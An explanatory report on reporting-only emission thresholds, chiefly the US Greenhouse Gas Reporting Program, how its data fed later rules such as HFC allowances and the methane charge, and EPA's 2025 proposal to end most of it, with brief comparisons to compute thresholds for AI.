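# Reporting-only emission thresholds and what they suggest for compute reporting

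## What a reporting-only threshold is

A reporting-only threshold is the level of an activity above which an operator must measure and report it, under a rule that does not limit the activity. For example, a factory that releases more than a given tonnage of a gas in a year must work out how much it released and report the figure to a public authority, but it may release the same amount or more the next year.

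Rules of this kind have existed longest in environmental law. The United States keeps a public register of toxic chemical releases, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), under a 1986 law. The European Union runs a register of industrial pollutants, and since 2010 large American sources of greenhouse gases have had to count and report their emissions. More recently, legislators have written thresholds for artificial intelligence, some based on the computation used to train a model and others on the size of a data centre. Those rules are too new to have much of a record, so this report looks at the older ones.

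A reporting-only threshold differs from a control requirement, which is a rule that limits, prices or prescribes how people carry out an activity. Examples of control requirements are a cap on a plant's annual tonnage, a tax on each tonne and an order to fit a filter. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP), which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created in 2009, has none of these. EPA's *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2009), which established the program, states that the rule "does not require control of greenhouse gases". Sources above certain levels only have to monitor and report.

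The programme's layout fits that description. Its rules for glass factories, *Subpart N—Glass Production* in the Code of Federal Regulations, have sections on who must report, which gases to count, how to calculate and monitor them, how to fill gaps in the data, what to submit and which records to keep, but no section setting an emission limit.

### The duties that remain

A reporting-only threshold sets no emission limit, but it can still carry substantial legal duties. In the US programme, *Subpart A—General Provision* (2009) of the Code of Federal Regulations requires each facility to name one person to sign the annual report. That person certifies the contents under penalty of law, including "the possibility of fine or imprisonment" for false or missing information. An operator who finds a substantive error has 45 days to send a corrected report. Operators must also write a monitoring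 plan and keep the underlying records for at least three years, or five if they have to use EPA's verification software. EPA may request the records and may audit the facility.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 166/2006* (2006) sets out a similar list for European operators. They must state whether each figure comes from measurement, calculation or estimation, and keep their records for five years. Member states set the penalties.

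A threshold also creates work for some operators who end up below it, because they have to find out whether they exceed it. The US threshold applies to emissions over a calendar year. A facility that doesn't pass 25,000 tonnes until December must still report for the year, so EPA pointed out that operators who expect to come near the threshold have an interest in collecting data from the start. The European regulation explicitly requires operators to gather the information they need to determine which releases they must report.

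In the US programme, a facility that has crossed the threshold keeps reporting until its emissions have stayed below 25,000 tonnes for five consecutive years, or below 15,000 tonnes for three. It can stop sooner if it shuts down the processes the rule covers. Facilities near the threshold therefore stay in the data instead of dropping in and out from year to year.

### What to count, and for whom

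Greenhouse gases differ in how strongly they warm the planet, so a rule that covers several of them needs a common unit. That unit is carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e): the mass of CO2 with the same warming effect as a given amount of another gas. The operator multiplies the tonnage of each gas by its global warming potential, which is its warming effect relative to the same mass of CO2, and adds up the results:

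CO2e = Σ (tonnes of gas *i* × global warming potential of gas *i*)

If a rule assigns methane a global warming potential of 28, a site that leaks 1,000 tonnes of methane has emitted 28,000 tonnes of CO2e. That alone would put the site over a 25,000-tonne threshold.

A facility is, roughly, everything on one site under one owner or operator. The US definition covers plants and equipment on adjoining properties under common ownership or control, even if a public road runs between them. The European definition covers all the installations that the same person or company operates on the same site. Under a 25,000-tonne facility threshold, a company with three plants of 20,000 tonnes each in different towns files nothing, but it would have to report if all three were on one site. Some commenters on the US proposal wanted company-level reporting, partly because a tonne of CO2 does the same harm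 wherever it comes from. EPA kept facility-level reporting for most reporters, reasoning that many of the rules it might later write would apply to plants rather than corporations.

A direct emitter is a facility that releases greenhouse gases on its own site, such as a power station or a cement works. A supplier is a producer or importer that reports the emissions its fuel or gas would cause when others use it. The US programme includes suppliers because millions of users each burn too little fuel for any facility threshold to cover them, and it is far easier to collect reports from a refinery than from drivers. This counts some emissions twice, because fuel that a large factory burns can appear in both the supplier's report and the factory's. EPA accepted this and said it did not intend the data to replace the national inventory, its separate annual estimate of total US emissions.

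For AI, the usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is expressed in floating-point operations (FLOP), for example 10^26 FLOP. Training compute is counted per model, whereas emission thresholds apply to a site's activity over a year.

### Coverage and the number of reporters

Lowering the threshold raises coverage, which is the share of a total, such as emissions, that the reporters account for. It also raises the number of reporters, each of whom has to install meters, keep records and have someone sign the report.

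An invented example shows how the two change. Ten facilities emit 600,000, 200,000, 90,000, 40,000, 30,000, 15,000, 10,000, 8,000, 5,000 and 2,000 tonnes CO2e a year, for a total of one million tonnes. A facility reports if its emissions are at or above the threshold.

| Threshold (tonnes CO2e a year) | Facilities that report | Coverage of the ten facilities' total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 | 1 | 60% |
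| 100,000 | 2 | 80% |
| 20,000 | 5 | 96% |
| 5,000 | 9 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100% |

Lowering the threshold from 100,000 to 20,000 tonnes adds three facilities and 16 percentage points of coverage. Lowering it further, to 5,000 tonnes, adds four more facilities but less than 4 percentage points of coverage.

The diminishing returns from lowering the threshold follow partly from arithmetic. If the threshold is *T* and total emissions are *E*, every facility below the threshold emits less than *T*, so each one that a lower threshold brings in adds less than *T/E* to coverage. With a threshold of 20,000 tonnes and total emissions of a million, each added facility contributes less than 2 percentage points. How quickly the returns fall depends on how unequal the facilities' emissions are. If all ten had emitted 100,000 tonnes, any threshold up to that figure would cover them all and any higher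 threshold would cover none, so there would be virtually no trade-off.

Cost further weakens the case for including small facilities, because much of the work of reporting does not depend on a plant's size. If each report costs $20,000 to prepare, the largest facility in the example pays about three cents per tonne reported, and the smallest pays ten dollars. EPA weighed coverage against the number of reporters when it set its threshold at 25,000 tonnes.

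A coverage figure means little unless readers know which total it is a percentage of. Suppose the country in the example also has cars, farms and homes that emit another million tonnes. The five facilities above the 20,000-tonne line still account for 96% of emissions from the ten facilities, but only 48% of national emissions. Both figures are correct, so an advocate can cite whichever one better supports their case.

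Coverage also measures only the share of the counted quantity. This hardly matters for greenhouse gases, since a tonne from a small boiler warms the planet as much as a tonne from a large one, but it matters a great deal for pollutants that differ in toxicity or mainly harm people nearby. The European register has a separate threshold for each pollutant, which avoids adding together amounts of different substances, such as mercury and carbon monoxide.

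### Three arrangements

What a reporting threshold adds depends on the other rules that apply to the same activity.

EPA's 2009 rule on greenhouse gases required reporting but set no emission limits. EPA noted that no mandatory federal programme then controlled the gases on its list. No such programme required anyone to report them either, except for certain power plants that already reported their CO2 under an older programme against acid rain. Power plants did face federal limits on other pollutants. For instance, the Clean Air Act already limited particulate pollution from coal-fired and oil-fired units above a certain size.

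The European Pollutant Release and Transfer Register (E-PRTR) adds yearly public reporting of releases to an existing permit system. Large industrial plants in the EU need permits that set conditions on their emissions, a requirement that goes back to Directive 96/61/EC of 1996. The register's thresholds determine only which plants must report, and a plant below them must still comply with its permit. The reported figures therefore often cover activities that an authority has already limited, and they can be used to check the permit system as well as to inform new policy.

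Several AI laws use a training compute threshold to trigger both reporting and other duties, such as assessing a model's risks. These are not reporting-only thresholds as defined here, because crossing them also imposes requirements on how developers work. This complicates any lesson from the environmental cases, since a developer who keeps a training run just under such a threshold may be avoiding the risk assessment rather than the reporting.

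### Why a regulator may want data first

A regulator that has not decided whether to regulate often lacks the facts it would need to decide well. In 2009 the United States already had its national inventory, but the economy-wide totals did not show which plants a given rule would affect, or how much emissions varied between plants that made the same product. EPA said that reports from direct emitters should inform decisions about "whether and how" to set emission standards for new industrial sources under the Clean Air Act. It wanted annual reports because a one-time survey would not show trends or how emissions responded to a policy. European officials had reasoned similarly. The European Commission's *COM(2004)634* (2004) presents a pollutant register chiefly as a way to inform the public, but adds that it is "a powerful information tool for the policy makers themselves".

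The case for collecting data first is strongest when a mistaken control would do a lot of harm and a few years' delay would do little. It also assumes that the data could affect whether the regulator sets a limit or what that limit is. If it could not, the reports would need another justification, such as informing the public.

Nearly every reporting-only rule raises two worries. Those who must report fear that reporting will lead to control, and others, sometimes including the same reporters, fear that it will produce paperwork nobody uses. When a programme's data later help set a limit, the paperwork has been used, but reporting has also led to control.

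The fear in 2009 that reporting would lead to emission controls had some basis. Some commenters told EPA that 25,000 tonnes was a likely threshold for future mandates to cut emissions, and they wanted reporting to begin at 10,000 so that the agency could see whether emissions were shifting to smaller sources below the mandate. EPA itself said that one advantage of a uniform threshold was that it would help evaluate policies with a single cut-off across industries, and it wrote openly of using the data to develop future programmes. The reporting rule is not itself a limit, and any limit would need its own legal basis and rulemaking, but a company could reasonably treat the reporting threshold as a hint about where a later limit might be set. Whether that counts against the reporting rule depends mostly on whether the later limit would be a good one.

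Whether the worry about paperwork is justified depends partly on how the reporting rule is designed. For the first months of 2010, when many plants would not yet have the required meters, EPA considered letting each facility calculate its emissions by any method it liked. The agency rejected this option because figures from inconsistent methods, with no good way to verify them, would be of questionable use. Instead, it temporarily allowed rougher inputs but required everyone to use the same equations. A looser rule would have been easier for facilities to follow, but it would have given them more reason to question the purpose of reporting.

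Common methods make data usable but don't ensure that anyone uses the data. Reporters bear most of the yearly costs either way, so an agency can keep requiring a form long after it has stopped reading the answers.

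## How the US greenhouse gas data entered later rules

GHGRP reports have played two roles in later rules. In some rules, a company's own reported figure determined how much it could produce, what it could claim or what it owed. In others, EPA used the reports to help describe an industry, and the rule might well have been the same without them. One way to tell the two roles apart is to ask what would have changed if a single company had reported a different number.

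### Allowances for refrigerant gases

Reported figures most clearly determined an outcome in the regulation of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases in most air conditioners and refrigerators. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020 directed EPA to cut US production and consumption of HFCs by 85% over about fifteen years. EPA therefore had to divide a shrinking national total among the companies that made or imported HFCs.

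Its 2021 rule did this using each company's past volumes. EPA took a company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019 and averaged them. The company's share of the sum of all such averages became its share of the main pool of allowances:

allowances = pool × (company's average ÷ sum of all companies' averages)

A hypothetical importer whose three highest years were 4, 5 and 6 million tonnes CO2e would have an average of 5 million. If all companies' averages added up to 400 million and the pool of allowances were 280 million, it would get allowances for 3.5 million tonnes. If it had reported a million tonnes more in each of those years, it would have got about 4.2 million.

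Much of that history came from the GHGRP, because producers and larger importers of HFCs had been reporting to it as suppliers. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025), the proposal to end most of the programme, acknowledges that the data inform the phase-down.

Importers of less than 25,000 tonnes CO2e a year did not have to report, so EPA had no record of them and had to ask for their figures in 2021. For a common refrigerant with a global warming potential of 1,430, that threshold is only about 17 tonnes of gas. An importer bringing in 15 tonnes a year was too small to matter to a national emissions total, but still needed allowances to stay in business.

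EPA also had more reason to check the historical figures that companies supplied in 2021 than the reports they filed in 2012. By 2021, companies knew that a high figure would be worth money, which they could hardly have known when they filed the earlier reports.

### Tax credits for stored carbon

Section 45Q of the US tax code gives companies a credit for each tonne of CO2 they capture and store. Under the Treasury's 2021 regulations, a company claiming the credit for underground storage needs an EPA-approved monitoring plan for the site and must report the amount stored to the GHGRP each year. Companies that inject CO2 to push out oil may instead follow an international standard and have an independent engineer certify the result.

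At the full rate of $85 a tonne, an annual report of 500,000 tonnes stored supports a claim of $42.5 million. The approval requirement also made it possible to check claims, because EPA publishes the plans it approves and anyone with access to the tax returns could compare the two. In 2020 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that companies without the required monitoring arrangements had claimed about $894 million of the roughly $1 billion in credits claimed since 2010.

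In its 2025 proposal, EPA treats this use as an extra benefit to other agencies, outside the purposes for which the Clean Air Act lets it collect data. That may be legally correct, but the reports still helped determine how much public money companies received.

### Landfills

The 2016 landfill rule made more modest use of GHGRP data. Landfill gas is about half methane and half CO2, with less than 1% other organic compounds. Since 1996, EPA has used those other compounds to decide which landfills must control their gas. The emission guidelines for existing landfills (EPA, 2016) kept that approach but lowered the control threshold for open landfills from 50 to 34 tonnes of the compounds a year. A large landfill that reaches the new threshold has 30 months to install a gas collection system.

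EPA used GHGRP data to estimate what the new threshold would achieve. The figure of 34 did not come from that data, since landfills report methane to the GHGRP and the threshold counts the other compounds. The agency updated its list of 1,851 existing landfills using landfills' reports for 2014, public comments, and information from state and local authorities. From that list, it estimated that 93 more landfills would have to control their gas in 2025, which would cut methane by 285,000 tonnes at a net cost of about $54 million.

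EPA also began to account for gas that escapes collection, which its proposal had not done. In the final rule, it assumed that systems collect 85% of the gas on average, citing public comments, the assumptions in the GHGRP's landfill calculations and separate cost analyses. At a landfill that generates 1,000 tonnes of methane, EPA now counted 850 tonnes as collected. If the equipment costs the same, that raises the cost per tonne collected by about 18%.

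This change made the rule look somewhat worse, but EPA still adopted the rule. EPA estimated its net benefits at $390 million for 2025, so moderate errors in the landfill data were unlikely to reverse the decision. A landfill's own GHGRP report did not determine whether it had to install anything.

The same rule also shows EPA collecting data before it regulates. Some landfills add liquids to their waste, and many commenters wanted a separate threshold for them. EPA decided it lacked the data to support one, so it required those landfills to report how much liquid they added and over what area. It said it would use the reports to consider later action.

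### Oil and gas standards, power plants and the national inventory

The EPA's methane standards for new and modified oil and gas sites (EPA 2016) required operators to look for leaks with infrared cameras. Operators had to survey well sites twice a year and compressor stations every quarter, and repair leaks within 30 days.

Under the Clean Air Act, a standard of this kind must rest on the best system of emission reduction that has been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. Emission reports can help an agency estimate how many sites exist and how much gas each loses, and therefore what it costs to avoid a tonne of methane, but they don't show whether a camera can find a leak. For 2025, EPA estimated costs of $640 million a year, partly offset by $110 million in sales of recovered gas, and climate benefits of $690 million. If the repairs had saved a fifth less methane, the climate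 benefits and gas sales together would only have equalled the costs, so emission estimates mattered more here than in the landfill rule.

In its 2025 proposal, EPA says only that it analysed GHGRP data to "inform" the 2016 standards. It does not say that the data determined how often operators must look for leaks, so it seems safest to count this use of the data as background.

The proposal's examples do not include the 2024 methane standards, which extended controls to existing oil and gas sites. In that case, the control rule influenced the reporting rule more clearly than the reverse. The 2024 standards let approved outsiders notify EPA of very large methane releases, of at least 100 kilograms an hour. Two months later, EPA revised subpart W, the part of the GHGRP that covers petroleum and natural gas, to require operators to report releases of that size. EPA (2016) had similarly amended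 subpart W in November 2016, adding leak-detection methods consistent with that year's standards so that operators could use their leak survey results in their emission reports.

EPA's 2025 proposal also lists the 2024 carbon standards for power plants among the rules that drew on GHGRP data, including data on carbon capture. In September 2026, EPA repealed most of those standards and proposed to repeal the remaining greenhouse gas limits on power plants (EPA, 2026).

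GHGRP reports also became an input to the national inventory. This use is different because the data help set a national figure, and no company owes or receives anything because of it. For example, EPA (2016), a memo on revising the inventory's figures for gas transmission and storage, described a study that combined field measurements, industry data and GHGRP reports to estimate leaks from that part of the industry.

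### Subpart W and the charge on methane

Oil and gas companies began reporting under subpart W with their 2011 emissions. For onshore production, a facility is all the wells and associated equipment that one operator has in a geological basin, so a 25,000-tonne threshold can cover hundreds of small sites, none of which would cross it alone.

The early reports left out parts of the oil and gas industry. EPA (2015) added gathering and boosting, meaning the pipes and compressors that carry gas away from the wells. It also added emissions from preparing hydraulically fractured oil wells for production, and the gas that pipeline operators release when they empty a section of pipe. These additions took effect in January 2016, so reported emissions could rise after that date even if no more gas escaped.

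Congress then based a methane charge on the reports. Section 136 of the Clean Air Act, added by the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, created a "waste emissions charge" for oil and gas facilities that reported more than 25,000 tonnes CO2e a year under subpart W, except those that distribute gas to local customers. The rate was $900 per tonne of methane for 2024 emissions, $1,200 for 2025 and $1,500 from 2026.

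Facilities did not pay for all their methane. Congress let each one emit a certain amount free of charge, depending on how much gas it handled:

| Part of the industry | Methane free of charge |
| --- | --- |
| Production | 0.20% of the gas sent to sale, or 10 tonnes per million barrels of oil if the facility sells no gas |
| Processing, gathering and boosting, liquefied gas storage and terminals | 0.05% of the gas sent to sale from or through the facility |
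| Transmission and underground storage | 0.11% of the gas sent to sale from or through the facility |

For a facility that reported more than 25,000 tonnes CO2e, the bill before any exemptions was:

charge = rate × (tonnes of methane reported − tonnes free of charge)

Suppose a production facility sells 50 billion cubic feet of gas in 2024 and reports 3,000 tonnes of methane. With a global warming potential of 28, that is 84,000 tonnes CO2e, so the charge applies. Its free amount is 0.20% of 50 billion, or 100 million cubic feet. A million cubic feet of methane weighs about 19.2 tonnes, so the free amount is 1,920 tonnes. The facility pays for the other 1,080 tonnes:

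1,080 × $900 = $972,000

At the 2026 rate the same emissions would have cost $1.62 million.

The charge did not always rise so smoothly. Suppose a smaller facility sells 10 billion cubic feet of gas, which exempts its first 384 tonnes of methane. If it reports 890 tonnes of methane and no other greenhouse gas, its total is 24,920 tonnes CO2e and it owes nothing. If it reports 900 tonnes, its total is 25,200 tonnes CO2e and it owes $900 on each of the 516 tonnes above the exemption, or $464,400. The jump occurs because the 25,000-tonne reporting threshold was also used as a payment threshold. Charging for all methane above the exempt amount, whatever the facility's total, would have avoided the jump but reached many more small operators.

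Two other provisions limited the charge. A company with several facilities could offset one facility's excess emissions against another's unused free amount. Facilities that complied with EPA's methane standards could become exempt once those standards were in force across the states concerned and met a test of overall stringency. The charge was partly a way to put pressure on the industry until the standards took effect.

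Congress recognised that the existing reports were a poor basis for charging operators. Section 136 required EPA to revise subpart W so that the reports and charges were based on empirical data and reflected total methane emissions. EPA's May 2024 revision added missing sources such as large abnormal releases, updated the calculation methods, and let operators use direct measurements in more cases.

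Congress postponed the charge before any company had paid it. EPA issued a separate rule in November 2024 on how to calculate and pay the charge. In March 2025 Congress disapproved that rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent regulation and bars the agency from reissuing it in substantially the same form. The disapproval removed the payment procedure but left the charge in the statute. On 4 July 2025 Congress amended the statute so that the charge now begins with emissions for 2034. The first payments under the cancelled rule would have been due in August 2025.

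EPA's 2025 proposal would suspend subpart W reporting until 2034 to match. The May 2024 revision remains in effect, although EPA has received three petitions against it and intends to reconsider parts of it.

### Why reported methane tends to be too low

Most methane figures under subpart W have come from calculation. In the simplest version, an operator counts its devices of a certain kind and multiplies by an emission factor, which is the average emission of such a device in some earlier sample:

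emissions = number of devices × emission factor

This works well if the devices are similar, but methane leaks vary widely in size. A few sites with a stuck valve or an unlit flare can release more methane than hundreds of ordinary sites combined.

Imagine 1,000 sites, of which 990 leak 1 kilogram an hour and ten leak 200. Together they release 2,990 kilograms an hour, two-thirds of it from the ten. Suppose researchers calculate an emission factor, the average leak per site, from a random sample of 30 sites. There is about a 74% chance that the sample includes none of the ten. The factor would then be 1, and the estimate for all the sites would be 1,000 kilograms an hour, a third of the true figure. If the sample includes one of the ten, the factor would be above 7, more than twice the true average. A larger sample would make the average more accurate, but it still would not show which operators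 had the large leaks.

Researchers have tested the official figures in several ways. Subramanian and colleagues (2015) measured emissions at 45 compressor stations and compared them with what operators would have reported under the GHGRP's rules. Zimmerle and colleagues (2015) used those measurements in a national estimate for gas transmission and storage, which EPA's 2016 inventory memo describes. Alvarez and colleagues (2018) estimated methane from the whole oil and gas supply chain using facility measurements, which they checked against aircraft data. Sherwin and colleagues (2024) combined about a million aerial measurements of sites in six regions. Nesser and colleagues (2024) used satellite observations from 2019 to estimate methane from all the main human sources across the lower 48 states.

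These studies did not all use the same official figure for comparison:

| Study | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GHGRP rules | Only 38% of the methane measured on site was reportable |
| Zimmerle and colleagues | National inventory | No statistically significant difference |
| Zimmerle and colleagues | GHGRP, for stations that had to report | Emissions about 2.6 times the reportable amount |
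| Alvarez and colleagues | National inventory | About 60% higher |
| Sherwin and colleagues | National inventory | Loss rate about three times as high in the six regions |
| Nesser and colleagues | National inventory, for oil and gas | 12% higher |
| Nesser and colleagues | GHGRP, for 70 landfills | Median 77% higher |

The Alvarez and Sherwin studies, which are cited most often against official methane data, compared their measurements with the inventory, so they don't directly show how wrong GHGRP reports were. The inventory covers the whole industry, whereas the GHGRP leaves out operators below the threshold, so GHGRP totals would be lower even if every report were accurate. The comparison by Zimmerle and colleagues avoids this problem because it includes only stations that had to report. The gap they found came from outdated emission factors, a small number of very large emitters, and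 sources that the rules excluded.

The inventory's own error is harder to estimate. Sherwin and colleagues found that losses ranged from 0.75% of gas production in one gas-rich region to 9.63% in a fast-growing oil region. Their regions accounted for about half of US onshore oil production but only 29% of gas production, so there is no good reason to assume their threefold gap applies to the whole country. Nesser and colleagues found a much smaller national gap, using a later edition of the inventory. All of these comparisons suggest that the inventory underestimates oil and gas methane, except the one for transmission and storage, where Zimmerle and colleagues' central estimate was somewhat below the inventory's.

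The landfill result bears on the 2016 rule because EPA assumed in its estimates for that rule that landfills collect 85% of their gas. Nesser and colleagues attributed the gap partly to landfills overestimating how much gas their systems collect. If real systems collect less than EPA assumed, the rule probably saves less methane than EPA expected. Overestimating collection may also have hidden uncollected gas worth controlling.

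*Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (2026), an investigation by the news site DeSmog, cites an industry consultant who predicted in 2025 that the revised subpart W could raise some companies' reported methane by four to ten times. Another consultant put the increase at roughly 16%. Both expected reported methane to rise, but their forecasts are too far apart to establish the size of the correction. EQT, a large gas producer, gave the revised rule as one reason for the rise in its reported methane in 2025.

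### How a payment changes the reported figure

Before 2022, reporting high methane emissions could embarrass a company, but it did not increase what the company owed the government. The methane charge would have cost companies $900 or more for every tonne above the free amount, giving them a direct financial reason to report less.

If measurement is optional, total reported emissions can be too low even when every facility follows the rule. Suppose two facilities each have a default figure of 1,000 tonnes, but one emits 600 tonnes and the other 1,400. The cleaner facility will measure and report 600, while the other will keep the default and report 1,000. Together they report 1,600 tonnes but emit 2,000, although the default was right on average. To avoid this, a regulator has to require every facility to measure, or set the default high enough that high emitters also prefer to measure.

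Emission factors also weaken the reason to repair leaks. If a company's bill depends on how many valves of a certain type it owns, replacing them with another type lowers the bill, but finding and fixing the worst one doesn't. Because the charge is partly a tax on owning equipment, the May 2024 revision mattered a lot to it, and companies that had put up with reporting for years had more reason to object to the new methods. According to the DeSmog investigation, many oil and gas companies publicly asked EPA to keep the GHGRP while the industry privately pressed for a weaker subpart W.

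Companies sometimes benefit from reporting higher figures. In the HFC allocation, higher past volumes brought more allowances, and a company claiming the storage credit gains by reporting more CO2 underground. A regulator who plans to reuse reported data should therefore check for errors in whichever direction now benefits the companies, which may not have been a concern when reporting began.

### Two thresholds in the states

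California and Washington set separate thresholds for reporting and payment. In both states a facility must generally report once it emits 10,000 tonnes CO2e a year, but it enters the carbon market only at 25,000. It then needs allowances for its emissions, which this report classes as a control requirement. California lets many facilities between the two thresholds file a shorter report without independent verification.

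Some commenters had asked EPA for much the same arrangement in 2009. Setting the reporting threshold below the payment threshold makes avoidance easier to notice, though the state will still miss some of it. For example, a plant that emits 26,000 tonnes a year and gets no free allowances would owe $780,000 a year if allowances cost $30. If it moved a boiler to a separate company next door, it might get below 25,000 tonnes and owe nothing. If 25,000 tonnes were also the reporting threshold, both plants could eventually stop reporting. With a reporting threshold of 10,000 tonnes, the state would still get data from the original plant if it had shrunk to 20,000 tonnes, but not from a new neighbour that emitted 6,000.

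The lower band also gives a state data on the facilities it would bring into the market by lowering the higher threshold. The drawback is more reports from facilities that add little to coverage.

New York has adopted two levels of reporting requirements without a carbon market. According to Mondaq's *New York Mandates Greenhouse Gas Emissions Disclosures Beginning 2026*, facilities there must report once their emissions reach 10,000 tonnes CO2e, and those above higher thresholds also need monitoring plans and third-party verification. The programme does not require emission cuts. New York counts each gas by its warming effect over 20 years instead of the usual 100, which gives methane a weight of about 84 instead of 28. A site emitting only methane therefore reaches the 10,000-tonne threshold at about 119 tonnes of methane, compared with 357 under the federal method.

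Many state programmes depend on the federal GHGRP, more for its equations than for its data. National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026) counts at least nine that draw on its rules. California's regulation cites the federal provisions as of specific dates, so later federal changes don't alter it. New Jersey's rules for gas utilities refer to the federal methods without fixing a version, and could become unworkable if EPA deletes those methods.

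### EPA's claim that it did not use most of the data

EPA states in its 2025 proposal that it has not used most of the data gathered since 2011 in its other work under the Clean Air Act. The next section covers the legal argument EPA bases on this claim, but the claim itself can be checked against the record.

The claim holds up fairly well as a count of industries. The GHGRP grew to 47 source categories, but the proposal's examples of standards that drew on the data cover only three industries: oil and gas, landfills and power plants. A GHGRP figure does not appear to have determined the standard in any of them. EPA had hoped in 2009 that the data would inform later rules, but for most industries those rules never followed.

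The claim looks weaker when costs are considered. EPA estimates that the programme costs reporters $303 million a year, including $256 million, or about 84%, for subpart W. Most of the spending is therefore on data from the industry whose data regulators and Congress have used most. The other categories together cost about $47 million a year. They include landfills, power plants, HFC suppliers and carbon storage sites, as well as the industries whose data EPA never used for a standard.

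The wording also leaves out the uses that affected companies most directly. HFC allowances come from the AIM Act and storage credits from the tax code, so neither counts as carrying out the Clean Air Act. The waste emissions charge does fall under that Act, but Congress postponed it before anyone paid. Uses created by other statutes should still count when judging whether the reports mattered to anyone.

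EPA's better argument is that it could have obtained the same information in other ways, for instance by sending a specific industry a one-off request when planning a rule. This is plausible for the landfill estimates, since EPA was already combining several sources. It is much less convincing for the HFC allocation, which needed up to nine years of past figures from companies that would gain from overstating them. EPA could have requested all the figures in 2021, as it did from the small importers, but far fewer of them would then have been reported before companies knew what was at stake.

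EPA's 2016 landfill rule required landfills to submit some reports and test results electronically. EPA expected that having these data on hand would reduce the number and size of information requests, save industry time and speed up reviews. These were compliance reports rather than GHGRP reports, but much the same reasoning applies to GHGRP data.

The case for an occasional survey instead of annual reporting is strongest for the small categories. In April 2024 EPA added five new ones, including ceramics and calcium carbide, which would have brought in fewer than 50 facilities in total. EPA had no planned rule that would use their data. A survey would probably have worked as well for these categories, but not for a charge based on each facility's annual emissions.

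## The proposal to end the US programme, 2025 to 2026

On 16 September 2025 EPA proposed to stop collecting most of the data it had gathered through the GHGRP for about fifteen years. The proposal would delete 46 of the programme's 47 source categories. The remaining category, subpart W, covers the oil and gas industry. EPA would end reporting for local gas distribution and suspend it for the industry's other nine segments until 2034, with their next reports due in March 2035. EPA presented the proposal as a response to two executive orders that President Trump signed in January 2025, one on energy and one on deregulation.

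About 8,200 facilities, suppliers and CO2 injection sites report each year. More than 5,000 would leave the programme for good, and about 2,800 would stop reporting for nine years. None of them would have to correct errors in earlier reports during that time, and EPA would switch off the software that accepts corrections, so mistakes in the figures for 2024 and earlier would probably stay in the public record.

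Oil and gas reporting might also cover far fewer facilities when it resumed. In six of the ten segments, operators report emissions from their engines, turbines and heaters under subpart C, the general category for fuel combustion, which EPA proposed to delete. EPA expected that once those emissions no longer counted, 67% of the facilities now above the 25,000-tonne threshold in these six segments would fall below it and eventually stop reporting, even if they emitted as much as before. It asked for comments on keeping subpart C for oil and gas alone.

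### What the savings figure covers

EPA estimated that reporters would save $303 million a year from 2025 to 2033 and about $50 million in 2034, or roughly $2.8 billion in total. When EPA discounted later savings, which are worth less than immediate ones, the total fell to $2.4 billion at a rate of 3% a year and $2.0 billion at 7%.

These are costs to the reporters, about $248 million a year in staff time and $55 million in running and maintaining equipment. EPA left out what oil and gas companies might spend to rebuild their monitoring systems in 2034. It said it could not quantify the effects on states, other federal agencies or the public. The total also doesn't subtract the cost of any replacement reports, although EPA suggested that other programmes could collect the data they need.

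About four-fifths of the ten-year saving comes from suspending oil and gas reports until 2034. The suspension would save each oil and gas reporter an average of roughly $90,000 a year. The permanent deletions would save about $50 million a year, or a little under $10,000 per reporter.

Much of the cost of oil and gas reporting is recent. Before adjusting for current wages and the number of reporters, EPA attributed $184 million a year to its May 2024 revision of subpart W, compared with $95 million for the whole programme before 2024. Easing the new methods could therefore achieve much of the saving without ending anyone's duty to report.

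### The argument from section 114

EPA created the programme under section 114 of the Clean Air Act, which lets it require information to develop particular plans and standards, to find out whether anyone is violating them, or to carry out any other provision of the Act, apart from some provisions on manufacturers of new vehicles. EPA may require this information "on a one-time, periodic or continuous basis".

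EPA argues that an annual reporting duty needs a close link to one of those purposes, particularly because the agency must consider the cost of reporting. It finds no such link for most of the programme. It has not set greenhouse gas standards for most of the industries that report, has no plans to set them, and does not need the reports to detect violations. The Treasury and the states use the data, but EPA says these uses do not carry out the Clean Air Act. It therefore concludes that it has no authority to require the reports, except from the oil and gas segments whose data it will need for the methane charge from 2034.

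EPA has a second argument in case a court rejects that conclusion. Under Section 114, the agency "may" require information, so it can choose not to. The Administrator no longer believes annual reports are necessary, and EPA could send a targeted request to an industry if it later decided to write a rule.

The two arguments could have different consequences for a later administration. In *U.S. EPA Proposes Major Rollback Of Federal Climate Disclosure Requirements*, an analysis from the law firm Jones Day, Einik (2025) points out that EPA's claim to lack authority would keep future administrations from reversing course. That would probably depend on a court agreeing with EPA, because under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. If EPA merely chose not to use its power, a later administration could restart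 the programme with a new rule.

In 2009 EPA read section 114 more broadly, as allowing it to collect annual data that would help it decide whether to regulate. Under that reading, EPA can require glass factories to report every year so that it can judge whether they need a standard. Under the 2025 reading, it could still send them a one-off request, but it could require annual reports only if they had a firmer connection to a standard or another provision of the Act.

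To argue that it had no authority to issue the reporting rule, EPA would have to explain why Congress ordered and funded it, as Einik notes. In its spending act for 2008, Congress provided $3.5 million and directed EPA to write a rule covering "all sectors of the economy". The next year it set aside at least $6.5 million to finish the rule and start carrying it out.

EPA replies that the spending acts paid for writing and starting the rule but did not require reporting to continue indefinitely. It also cites its 2009 statement that it could have issued the rule under section 114 without instruction from Congress. This reply works well against the claim that Congress made the programme permanent, but less well as an answer to Einik's question, because in 2009 EPA also assumed that section 114 allowed the reporting.

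Section 114 creates a further difficulty because it expressly permits continuous collection of information and covers almost any provision of the Act. The argument from discretion looks easier to defend, but the Supreme Court has held that an agency reversing a policy must consider whether people have seriously relied on the old one. EPA invited comments on reliance only where it relates to the purposes listed in section 114, which could leave out a company that built a carbon storage project expecting to prove its claim to tax credits through the GHGRP.

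### How the absence of controls counted against the reports

The 2009 rule set no emission limits, which might have made it easier for companies to accept. By 2025 the lack of limits had become an argument for ending the rule. EPA had written few standards that needed the data, so it could say that most of the reports served no purpose under the Act.

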